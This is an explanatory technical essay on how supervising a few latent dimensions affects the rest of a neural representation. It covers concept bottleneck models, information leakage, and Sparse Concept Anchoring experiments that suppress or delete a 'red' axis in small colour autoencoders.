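# How supervising a few latent dimensions changes the rest of a representation

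## What it means to supervise a few dimensions of a representation

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its output. The encoder is the part of the network that computes this list, and each number is one dimension of the representation. Researchers call the representation latent, meaning hidden, because it is not in the data.

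A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a single coloured heart on a black background contains 12,288 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. Yet someone could describe it by giving only the shape and its size, colour and position. An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to compress the picture to perhaps ten numbers, and a second, the decoder, to redraw it from those ten. For *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) built a test set of roughly similar pictures, Color-dSprites, by giving simple shapes random colours.

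Now suppose people have recorded only the size of the heart, and only for some of the pictures. A developer can train the network so that the first of the ten numbers matches the recorded size. That number is then a labelled dimension, and the other nine are free dimensions. Colour and position are unlabelled concepts. They vary from picture to picture and the decoder needs them, but no label determines which of the ten numbers should represent them.

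### The training objective

Write $z = (z_L, z_F)$ for the representation of an input $x$, with the labelled dimensions in $z_L$ and the free ones in $z_F$. Most methods in this literature minimise some version of

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}(z_L, c) + \mu\, L_{\text{structure}}(z_L, z_F).$$

The task loss measures how badly the network does its main job. For an autoencoder, it is the squared difference between the original picture and the redrawn one; for a classifier, it is the error in the final answer. The concept loss measures how far the labelled dimensions are from the labels $c$, and applies only to labelled examples. The optional structural term constrains the overall shape of the representation, for instance by pushing examples apart or penalising correlation between labelled and free dimensions. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the concept and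 structural terms count relative to the task loss. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) write their loss as a sum of these three terms in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. The older methods below fit the same template, with some terms changed or missing.

The concept loss contains no $z_F$, so one might expect it to leave the free dimensions alone. In general it doesn't, because the two groups share most of their machinery. Training works by gradient descent: for every weight in the network, it computes how a small change would affect the loss, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the encoder first computes a hidden layer $h_\theta(x)$ with weights $\theta$, and then reads off $z_L = A h_\theta(x)$ and $z_F = B h_\theta(x)$. The gradient of the concept loss with respect to $B$ is zero. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$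 is not:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{concept}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{concept}}}{\partial z_L}\, A\, \frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

A step $\Delta\theta$ along this gradient shifts the free dimensions by about $B\,(\partial h_\theta/\partial\theta)\,\Delta\theta$, even though they have no labels. For example, if the hidden layer gets better at detecting edges because edges help to judge size, the inputs change for every free dimension that depends on that layer.

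The decoder also connects the labelled and free dimensions, because it reconstructs the picture from $z_L$ and $z_F$ together. The reconstruction error that trains the free dimensions therefore depends on the information already in the labelled ones. Once the first number reliably encodes size, the decoder can get the size right without the free dimensions. The remaining errors are in colour and position, so training pushes the free dimensions to encode those. But the reconstruction loss doesn't prevent them from encoding size as well, which is one reason to add a structural term.

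Structural terms can tie the dimensions together even more directly. Fraser and Wielopolski rescale every representation to length one, so the squares of its coordinates sum to one. If training pulls an example to 0.8 on the labelled coordinate, only 0.36 of the squared length remains for the others. Whether colour ends up somewhere convenient depends on the data and the design, so we can't predict it from this algebra.

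### Three families of design

The concept bottleneck model is the strictest design. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into a concept predictor $g$, which maps the input to named concepts, and a final predictor $f$, whose only input is those concept predictions. For a knee X-ray, $g$ estimates properties such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $f$ predicts the arthritis grade from them. In the basic version, every dimension of the bottleneck has a label. There are three ways to train the model.

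Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. At test time $f$ receives predicted concepts instead, which it was not trained on. Sequential training fits $g$ first, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the joint model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches the sequential one. Only joint training passes the task gradient to the concept predictor, so it can change how the predictor represents "bone spur" in whatever way improves the grade prediction.

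Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled attributes such as wing colour and beak shape:

| Training | What the final predictor learns from | Error on species | Average error on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a frozen concept predictor | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Predictions that change during training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
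| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3%, read out afterwards |

Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck without making the concept predictions worse. Concept error alone therefore can't show whether those predictions carry extra information. They can do so when they are soft, meaning that $g$ passes on a probability such as 0.83 instead of the 0 or 1 of a hard concept. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this leakage to the choice of soft over hard concepts.

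A bottleneck's accuracy is limited by its concepts. If the labelled attributes do not determine the species, the concept set is incomplete. A common remedy is the hybrid bottleneck, which adds free dimensions beside the labelled ones and passes both to $f$. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses the name "concept sidechannel models" for all models that predict from concepts plus something else. Free dimensions can also be meant to reduce leakage. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura added unsupervised concepts because they blamed leakage on bottlenecks too small for the information in an image. Hybrids need joint training because the free dimensions have no labels to learn from in advance.

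Semi-supervised autoencoders start from reconstruction instead of a final answer. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, divided the encoder's output into variables $\hat y$ that predict a class label and variables $z$ without labels. The label "5" is not enough to redraw a particular handwritten 5, so something else has to supply the slant and the width of the stroke. Their loss adds a reconstruction error, a classification error and a structural penalty on the covariance between the two groups:

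$$C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(\hat y_i^n - \bar y_i)(z_j^n - \bar z_j)\Big]^2.$$

Here $n$ runs over a batch of $N$ examples and the bars denote batch averages. The penalty is zero when no labelled variable is linearly correlated with any free one. Examples without labels have no classification term.

Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, applied the same division to variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution over representations instead of a single point. The developer specifies the variables that people understand, such as which digit the image shows, and leaves the rest to the network. Their digit model uses a prior, the distribution assumed before any image is observed, in which digit and handwriting style are independent. The training objective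 penalises encodings that diverge from the prior, and this penalty serves as the structural term.

The third family adds a concept loss somewhere inside an ordinary network, and the placement of that loss matters a good deal. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts concepts on one branch and the answer on another, editing the predicted concepts doesn't change the answer, because the answer branch doesn't take them as input. Anchoring avoids this by applying the loss to the layer that the rest of the network does take as input. Fraser and Wielopolski tried anchoring on small autoencoders for colours. They choose a direction $v$ before training and add the loss $1 - \hat z \cdot v$ for labelled examples, where $\hat z$ is the representation rescaled to length one. The loss is 0 when $\hat z$ points along $v$, 1 when it is at right angles to $v$, and 2 when it points the opposite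 way. For concepts that need more than one direction, they penalise the squared coordinates outside a chosen group of dimensions.

"Few labels" can mean few labelled concepts or few labelled examples. Cheung and colleagues label few concepts. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) mostly labels every factor, but for only 100 or 1,000 images, and includes a side condition where only two factors have labels. Fraser and Wielopolski label few concepts and few examples. The side effects discussed here come mainly from labelling few concepts, which leaves part of the representation with no target, whereas having few examples makes a labelled dimension less precise.

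### How to tell where a concept went

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Correlation is a weaker test of independence. If $A$ takes −1, 0 and 1 equally often and $B = A^2$, their correlation is zero, but $A$ determines $B$ completely and their mutual information is 0.92 bits. A penalty on covariance can therefore reach zero while the free dimensions still carry information about the label.

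Leakage can be defined in these terms. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ its learned representation and $Y$ the final answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Concept-task leakage occurs when $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, and interconcept leakage occurs when $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$ for some other concept $C_j$. The comparison with the true value is needed because concepts can be correlated. Suppose half the hearts are large, 80% of the large ones are red and 80% of the small ones are blue. True size then carries 0.28 bits about colour, so a size dimension leaks information about colour only if it carries more than 0.28 bits. In practice, representations are continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate these quantities or use substitutes.

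The usual alternative to supervising dimensions is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a representation that is already fixed. The 9.3% in the table comes from linear probes on the ordinary network. Probes can show that information is available in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a more complex form.

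Researchers often grade a probe, or a single dimension, by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used AUC to test purity when concepts are independent in the data. A pure dimension should score near 1.0 on its own concept and near 0.5 on the others. An AUC far below 0.5 also indicates information about the concept, but with the ranking reversed.

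Intervening on a labelled dimension means setting its value by hand and observing how the output changes. This tests how the model uses the dimension, rather than what information the dimension contains. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a helpful expert by replacing predicted concepts with true ones, group by group, and tracking the accuracy of the final answer. These interventions show what affects the model's output, not what causes the outcome in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may predict arthritis without causing it, yet correcting the model's estimate of swelling can still improve its predicted arthritis grade. In a hybrid bottleneck, correcting a labelled dimension leaves the free dimensions unchanged, so they keep any evidence they hold about the old value.

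Much of this work aims for disentanglement. The term has no single agreed definition, but the common intuition is that a change in one underlying factor should change one part of the representation, so that enlarging a heart changes the size dimension and nothing else. In the study that introduced Color-dSprites, Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways into new variables that each depend on all the factors and yet have the same distribution. A method that sees only images therefore cannot tell the scrambled version from the original without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Labels on size remove some of this ambiguity, but how much they constrain the representation of colour and position is a separate question.

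### Four fates of an unlabelled concept

An unlabelled concept may cluster around a labelled one. For example, a very large heart fits in the frame only if it is near the middle, so pictures with central hearts may gather near the region for "large" even though nobody labelled position. An unlabelled concept may also leak into a labelled dimension, so that the size number shifts with colour by more than the true sizes explain. It may be encoded in a free dimension, where a probe can find it and a person can perhaps adjust it separately. Or it may be lost, so that no part of the representation distinguishes a red heart from a blue one.

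These outcomes can overlap. Colour might sit mostly in a free dimension and also leave a trace in the size dimension. Clustering can occur alongside the other three outcomes because it describes distances between examples, while they describe where information is held. Which outcomes occur depends largely on the task loss. Losing colour adds to an autoencoder's error on every picture it reconstructs, but it doesn't increase the loss of a classifier that needs only size. Cheung and colleagues note that supervised training often discards variation such as style or pose.

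Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect and how much it matters. Fraser and Wielopolski expect related concepts to become organised around an anchored one, which would make a small number of labels very useful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that unlabelled information leaked into the labelled dimensions even when the model also had free dimensions, and they conclude that explanations based on the labelled dimensions can mislead. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary for accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, and that suitable training can keep it from interfering with interventions. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, prove that labelling size can guarantee that size stays the same when the free dimensions change, but not that colour stays the same when the size dimension changes.

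## The view that other concepts fall into order around an anchored one

Labels are expensive, and most of what a large network learns will never have any, but Fraser and Wielopolski argue that a few can be enough. Their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, assigns a few chosen concepts to fixed places in the representation. Rare labelled examples pull those concepts into place, and training arranges the rest. They expect similar concepts to settle near the anchored one and unrelated concepts to lie at right angles to it. They published the final version in April 2026, in the proceedings of a workshop on geometry in representation learning.

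Most interpretability work searches for concepts after training. Fraser and Wielopolski give several reasons to decide beforehand where concepts go in the representation. Networks become harder to reshape after the early part of training, so structure is easier to impose at the start. Related concepts already tend to cluster, and anchoring builds on that tendency. A developer who knows where a concept sits can remove it without first having to find it. There may also be only a few concepts that matter for safety. Researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and only a small subset concerned safety. Anchoring a handful of concepts should therefore leave the network free to learn everything else.

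If this is right, labels for one concept also tell a developer roughly where to find its unlabelled relatives.

### The loss terms

Normalising every representation to length one, $\hat z = z/\lVert z \rVert_2$, puts them all on a sphere, where they differ only in direction. The dot product of two normalised representations is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 1 if they coincide to −1 if they are opposite.

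Normalisation alone would let all the points gather in one patch of the sphere, where it is hard to act on one concept without affecting the others. A separation term pushes them apart. For a batch of $B$ examples it is

$$\Omega_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}.$$

Because of the exponent, this term pushes nearby points apart but has almost no influence on how distant points lie relative to each other. Two points 10 degrees apart add 0.22 to the sum, while two points 30 degrees apart add less than a millionth.

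Because 100 is an even number, the printed formula penalises two exactly opposite points as heavily as two identical ones. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1*, the project's notebook for its main model, instead uses a shifted cosine, $(1+\cos\theta)/2$, in the separation term. This runs from 0 to 1, so opposite points receive no penalty. The difference matters once red has an anchor and some other colour has to go opposite it.

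The remaining terms position particular concepts. The anchor term pulls labelled examples towards the chosen direction $v$. The subspace term suits concepts such as hue, which runs in a circle, and pulls labelled examples into a set of coordinates $D$:

$$\Omega_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \hat z \cdot v, \qquad \Omega_{\text{subspace}} = \sum_{i \notin D} \hat z_i^2.$$

Each term has a repelling counterpart:

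$$\Omega_{\text{anti-anchor}} = \max(0,\ \hat z \cdot v), \qquad \Omega_{\text{anti-subspace}} = \sum_{i \in D} \hat z_i^2.$$

The attracting terms need labels because they apply only to examples of the concept. The repelling terms, which are meant to keep a region of the sphere clear, can apply to every example without labels.

Two four-dimensional points that differ only in the sign of their first coordinate show how the terms behave. Red's anchor is $(1,0,0,0)$, the anti-anchor term pushes points away from the opposite direction, $(-1,0,0,0)$, and the anti-subspace term pushes the first coordinate toward zero.

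| Term | Applies to | Penalty at (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | Penalty at (−0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Examples labelled red | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Subspace, first two axes | Examples labelled vibrant | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Anti-anchor | All examples | 0 | 0.70 |
| Anti-subspace, first axis | All examples | 0.49 | 0.49 |

### Training on colours

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on small colour autoencoders. Each input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. In the main model, the encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 16 units, and the representation between them has four dimensions. Three would be too few, because the surface of an ordinary sphere has only two dimensions and colour has three.

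They fixed red to the first axis and trained 60 networks per experiment, each from a different random seed. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples (about 0.09%) were labelled "red". In the main experiment they also labelled about 108 examples as "vibrant", meaning bright and fully saturated, and pulled them into the plane of the first two axes.

The labels were deliberately noisy. A colour with components $r$, $g$ and $b$ received the label "red" with probability

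$$p = 0.08\left[r\left(1 - \frac{g}{2} - \frac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8.$$

Pure red got the label 8% of the time, orange about 0.8% and yellow about 0.03%. The same red could have the label in one batch but not in the next. Fraser and Wielopolski labeled the colors this way to imitate the incomplete labels a developer might have for internet text.

The 0.09% figure counts labelling events, however, and the 96,064 examples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour came up about 188 times. By the formula above, pure red alone should have received about 15 labels, and roughly 30 of the 512 colours, or about 6%, should have received at least one. The supervision is still light, but a dataset with less repetition might need a larger share of its examples labelled.

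### Where the other colours settled

The idea that anchoring one concept organises related ones came from an earlier forum post by the same project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*. It described a similar four-dimensional network with red anchored to a point. The other primary and secondary colours formed an evenly spaced colour wheel, although no label specified their order. The post concluded from this that anchored concepts might act as attractors for related ones.

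But vibrancy was labelled as well as red, and according to the post, training pulled vibrant colours of every hue towards the plane of the first two axes. The stated confidence in the post's four main conclusions ranges from 60% to 90%, and is lowest for the claim that a few anchors can influence the wider representation without distorting the relationships between concepts.

A follow-up notebook, *Experiment 1.8*, tried to separate these influences by training one network for each of the 31 possible combinations of five loss terms. Without the separation term, the points bunched up on one side of the sphere. Without the plane term, hues spread into the other dimensions. Without the anchor, red no longer sat at its assigned point. Fraser and Wielopolski describe similar roles in the later model, where the subspace term encouraged the colour wheel to form and the anchor rotated it until red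 lined up with its axis. These results don't settle how much of the order the anchor creates and how much is already in the data.

They also removed the vibrant labels altogether, first in *Experiment 2.5*. A single network with only red anchored put red where it belonged and kept similar colours close together, but the colour wheel disappeared, and the notebook describes the other vibrant hues as "positioned arbitrarily". On this evidence, the anchor fixes the position of its own concept and similar colours stay close together, but the overall layout is unpredictable. The intervention results are more favourable to the view because they measure how far each colour extends along the red axis.

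### Suppressing red

Suppression is a temporary edit to the representation while the network runs. It subtracts the part that points along the red direction:

$$\hat z' = \hat z - (\hat z \cdot v)\,v.$$

A colour at right angles to red has no component along $v$, so subtraction leaves it unchanged. Pure red lies almost exactly on $v$, so subtraction leaves a vector close to zero, near the centre of the sphere, where the decoder received no training.

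Fraser and Wielopolski worked out what error to expect. With almost no input, the decoder's output depends mainly on its built-in constants, which they assumed would produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so every channel would be off by 0.5, and the mean squared error would be $0.5^2$, or 1/4.

The measured error for red rose from almost zero to 0.284. The errors for lime and purple, which are a quarter of the way round the colour wheel from red on either side, did not change, and neither did those for black, white or the greys. Fraser and Wielopolski call 1/4 a theoretical bound, but it is a prediction that depends on the grey assumption. The main model's error exceeded it, and other versions of the network had errors of 0.234 and 0.213. A decoder that turned red into cyan would have produced an error of 1.

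The colours between red and lime provide a better test of the geometry. Suppression shifts a representation by a distance equal to its cosine with the red direction. If the decoder responds roughly in proportion to that shift, squared error should grow with the square of the cosine. If training has also placed colours according to their similarity to red, error should grow with the square of similarity too. Fraser and Wielopolski built a similarity score from hue, saturation and brightness, and its square accounted for 99% of the variation in error in their selected model. Error rose by 0.154 for orange and 0.046 for yellow, although neither colour had its own anchor and yellow was almost never labelled red.

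This is the best support for the view that other concepts fall into order around an anchored one. With labels concentrated on red and its closest neighbours, a developer could have predicted how much an edit would affect more distant colours.

### Deleting the axis also destroys cyan

Suppression leaves the network's weights intact, so anyone who controls the network can switch the suppression off. For permanent removal, Fraser and Wielopolski used weight ablation, setting to zero the encoder weights and bias that produce the first coordinate and the decoder weights applied to it.

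Unlike suppression, deletion takes place before normalisation. Suppose the encoder would have produced (2, 0.1, 0, 0.1) for a red input. Deletion leaves (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1), which normalisation scales to about (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). Components that barely mattered before now make up the whole representation, and the decoder decodes them as an ordinary colour.

The expected error changes accordingly. Fraser and Wielopolski assumed that the leftover direction is effectively random, so that the output is equally likely to be any colour. For a number $r$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of $(1-r)^2$ is 1/3, and so is the average of $r^2$. Each of the three channels therefore contributes 1/3, and

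$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-r)^2 + g^2 + b^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The measured error for red was 0.333, which is close to the error expected from random output. This doesn't prove that the output was random, because a network that always turned red into black, yellow or magenta would also have an error of exactly 1/3.

Deletion removed red, but it also removed cyan. The table shows how much each edit raised the error. Colours on the other side of the wheel, from pink round to azure, follow nearly the same pattern.

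| Colour, with hue angle from red | Suppression, main model | Deletion, main model | Deletion, only red anchored | Deletion, axis reserved for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 0° | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Orange, 30° | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Yellow, 60° | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Lime, 90° | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Green, 120° | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
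| Teal, 150° | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| Cyan, 180° | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.248 | 0.000 |
| Mid-grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In the main model, deleting the first coordinate causes damage around cyan that almost mirrors the damage around red, because the deletion removes both ends of the axis. The anchor had fixed only the positive end, for red, and cyan, the complement of red, had ended up at the negative end. No loss term discouraged this, since the separation term in the code does not penalize opposite points.

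Suppression left cyan unharmed only because the version in *Experiment 2.4.1* is limited to colours within 90 degrees of red. The formula printed above would flatten cyan's negative component too. A third edit in the notebook, repulsion, confirms this explanation. It rotates every colour in red's half of the sphere until it is 89 degrees from the red direction. Repulsion raised the error for red by 0.333, exactly as deletion did, and left cyan unchanged.

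Cyan ended up on red's axis even in the runs with only red anchored, so the second anchor was not the cause. Cyan sometimes carried the label "vibrant" in the main model, but it had no labels of any kind in *Experiment 2.5.1*, which repeated the red-only set-up with 60 seeds. Suppression was still selective in that experiment, but deletion still raised the error for cyan by 0.248.

Those runs also show that the placement of the other hues was only partly arbitrary. In the selected red-only network, the damage from deletion falls steadily from red to lime, then rises towards cyan. The hues had therefore lined up in order along the red axis, even though they formed no recognisable pattern in the other three dimensions. Across all 60 seeds, squared similarity to red explained an average of 92% of the variation in suppression error, and 85% in the worst run.

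So the view holds up well along the anchored axis. But someone who read that axis as "amount of red" would not have expected deleting it to destroy cyan. Lime and cyan are equally unlikely to carry the label "red", yet the labelled coordinate is near zero for lime and strongly negative for cyan. The coordinate therefore carries information about an unlabelled concept that the label lacks, which is interconcept leakage by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition.

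### Reserving an axis for red

An obvious repair is to push other colours away from the point opposite red. Fraser and Wielopolski tried this in *Experiment 2.8*, using the anti-anchor term in a four-dimensional network. It cleared the area opposite red, but many of the displaced colours moved into red's half of the sphere. Pinks, greys and greens now depended on the first coordinate. When the researchers deleted that coordinate, cyan did come out with little error, but most greys became far too bright and the largest error reached 0.74.

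*Experiment 2.9* suggests that the network may have had too little room to satisfy all the constraints. It proposes adding dimensions to the representation and layers to the encoder and decoder, so that the network can bend the space further. The final version, *Experiment 2.9.1*, has five dimensions, with two hidden layers of ten units in both the encoder and the decoder. It also adds the anti-subspace term, which penalises any use of the first axis in either direction.

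That penalty also applies to red, so it works against the anchor. Timing resolves the conflict. The anti-subspace term is strong at first and empties the axis. After about 200 of the 1,500 training steps, the anchor takes over and pulls red into the freed space.

The repair worked and required no new labels. Deletion raised the error for red by 0.343 and left the error for cyan unchanged. Apart from red and its neighbours, no colour in the test had an error increase of more than 0.0025. The error still rose for orange and pink, as it should if deletion is meant to remove reddish colours in proportion to their redness.

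It isn't clear which change was responsible. Compared with the main model, the successful network had an extra dimension, a deeper encoder and decoder, and two repelling terms. *Experiment 2.8* shows that the anti-anchor is not enough by itself in four dimensions, but Fraser and Wielopolski do not report how the larger network behaves without repulsion.

They also deleted a concept that spans two dimensions. In this experiment red had no anchor, and labels on about 100 vibrant examples pulled bright hues into the first two axes. Deleting both axes raised the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and left black, grey and white intact. The colours without hue had therefore settled in the two free dimensions, although no labels were used to place them there.

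As a smaller side effect, the deletion made red, green and blue come out darker and yellow, cyan and magenta come out brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski trace this to the shape of the colour space. Without hue, every colour collapses towards the line of greys between black and white. Pure red, with one of three channels on, lies nearer the black end, while yellow, with two on, lies nearer the white end.

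### How dependable the method is

The errors in the table come from the best networks, not typical ones. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each network on selectivity, reconstruction loss and how well it matched the intended layout. Selectivity, written $R^2$, is the share of variation in error explained by similarity to red. They discarded every network that another outperformed overall on these measures, then chose the most selective of the rest.

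For suppression, this choice makes little difference, since selectivity across the 60 main-model runs was 0.95 ± 0.02. For deletion with a reserved axis, selectivity was 0.86 ± 0.15, and individual runs in *Experiment 2.9.1* ranged from 0.06 to 0.98. At the bottom of that range, the damage is almost unrelated to how red a colour is. Training 60 tiny networks and keeping the best takes minutes, but nobody could do that with a large language model. Deleting the two hue axes in *Experiment 2.7.1* gave 0.82 ± 0.05, which is less selective on average but more consistent.

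Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variability of deletion to normalisation, which sends what remains of red in an arbitrary direction. They suggest replacing the deleted component with a constant optimised for the purpose. Suppression has a similar weakness, because its result depends on what the decoder produces from an unfamiliar input.

The hand-set schedules are another limitation. Every loss weight changed during training, and the researchers set the timing while watching animations of the representation as it developed. They found no fixed weights that worked well in any experiment. In the main model, the weights of the separation, anchor and subspace terms all fell to zero by step 1,425, so the network trained on reconstruction alone for its last 75 steps. The layout survived those steps, but they are too few to show that it would survive long training without the extra terms.

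An earlier approach, which introduced the primary and secondary colours first and added other shades in stages, was even more fragile. According to *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, another post from the project, about a quarter of those runs ended with "crumpled" representations in which the colours were out of order. Training on all the colours from the start gave more consistent results.

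Deletion may also leave traces. Deleting the first coordinate removes most of a red input's length, so its vector is unusually short before normalisation. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that someone inspecting the encoder could use this to detect what a developer had removed, and perhaps to recover it. They also expect a deleted concept to have a lasting effect on the remaining dimensions.

Colour is a favourable case because its labels are unambiguous and anyone can calculate how similar two colours are before training starts. In the main model, a developer who knew the colour wheel could have guessed that cyan would end up opposite red. For a concept such as deception, people disagree about the labels, and there is no agreed way to identify its opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski name transformers, the architecture behind language models, as the next test, but leave open which layers to apply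 the geometric constraints to.

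## The view that unlabelled information contaminates the labelled dimensions

Fraser and Wielopolski treated cyan's place on the red axis as a design fault, and a redesigned network fixed it. Critics of concept bottlenecks expect faults like this almost everywhere. They argue that a labelled dimension can predict its own concept almost perfectly and still carry information about much else, so its name gives people false confidence. Espinosa Zarlenga, who disagrees, calls this the prevailing view. Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists this leakage as one of the method's three main limitations, alongside the cost of labels and the failure to model how concepts depend on each other.

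The objection is based on the concept loss, which rewards a dimension for containing enough information to recover the concept but does not penalise extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case a dimension could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

### A single concept that predicts too well

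Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for extra information by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. They trained a separate model for each of ten clinical concepts on 36,369 knee X-rays, then compared each model's predictions of the arthritis grade with those of a predictor given the concept's true value. The table gives the root mean squared error in the grade (lower is better).

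| What the final predictor receives | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Predictions, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictions, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predictions, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single predicted concept could be far more useful than its true value for predicting the arthritis grade. In the clearest case, the true value of the tenth concept gives an error of 0.80. The joint model reached 0.44 using only the dimension named after that concept, almost as good as with all ten dimensions, so that dimension must have encoded much of the grade itself.

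Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, which rewards the concept predictor for passing on anything that helps predict the grade. They suggested that only independent training may achieve what concept bottlenecks are meant to do. They also judged sequential training to be roughly in line with the true concepts, since it doesn't reward the concept predictor in this way. Their results give some reason to doubt that judgement, because the sequential model beat the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and results hardly varied between runs.

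Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, for models trained on bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. The maps are weaker evidence than the X-ray errors. The researchers concede that existing saliency methods may not suit these models. Also, all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can get "wing pattern" right by recognising the species from the whole bird.

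### How a correct concept can carry the answer

Suppose a concept and the final answer are independent coin flips, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. A concept predictor produces these outputs:

| | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Concept absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Rounding each output to 0 or 1 gives the right concept every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. Yet each of the four values also identifies the answer:

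$$I(\hat C; Y) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(C; Y) = 0.$$

The whole bit is concept-task leakage.

The leak barely raises the concept loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value. The leaky model's loss averages 0.1643. A model that gave 0.85 whenever the concept was present and 0.15 whenever it was absent would reveal nothing about the answer, and its loss would be 0.1625. The leak therefore adds about 0.0017 to the concept loss, while the task loss can fall from 0.693, the value for a coin flip, to zero. Joint training would favour the leaky model unless the concept loss had a weight of about 400. Margeloiu and colleagues, following Koh and colleagues, used a weight of 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

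Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give a more natural example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts don't distinguish them. But a concept predictor could make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats, and do the reverse for dogs. The final predictor could then identify the animal by comparing the two probabilities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as shortcut learning, in which a network gets right answers by using an unintended pattern.

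These codes depend on a concept predictor that has access to the final answer during training. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that information leaks even without it. A typical concept predictor computes hidden features $h(x)$ and outputs

$$\hat c = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The decision boundary is where $w \cdot h(x) + b = 0$ and the output is 0.5. The sum $w \cdot h(x) + b$ equals the signed distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of $w$. The function $\sigma$ maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1 and preserves order, so the final predictor can recover the distance from the output. An input far inside the "present" region might get 0.99 and one near the boundary 0.6. Anything that changes the distance also changes the output, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

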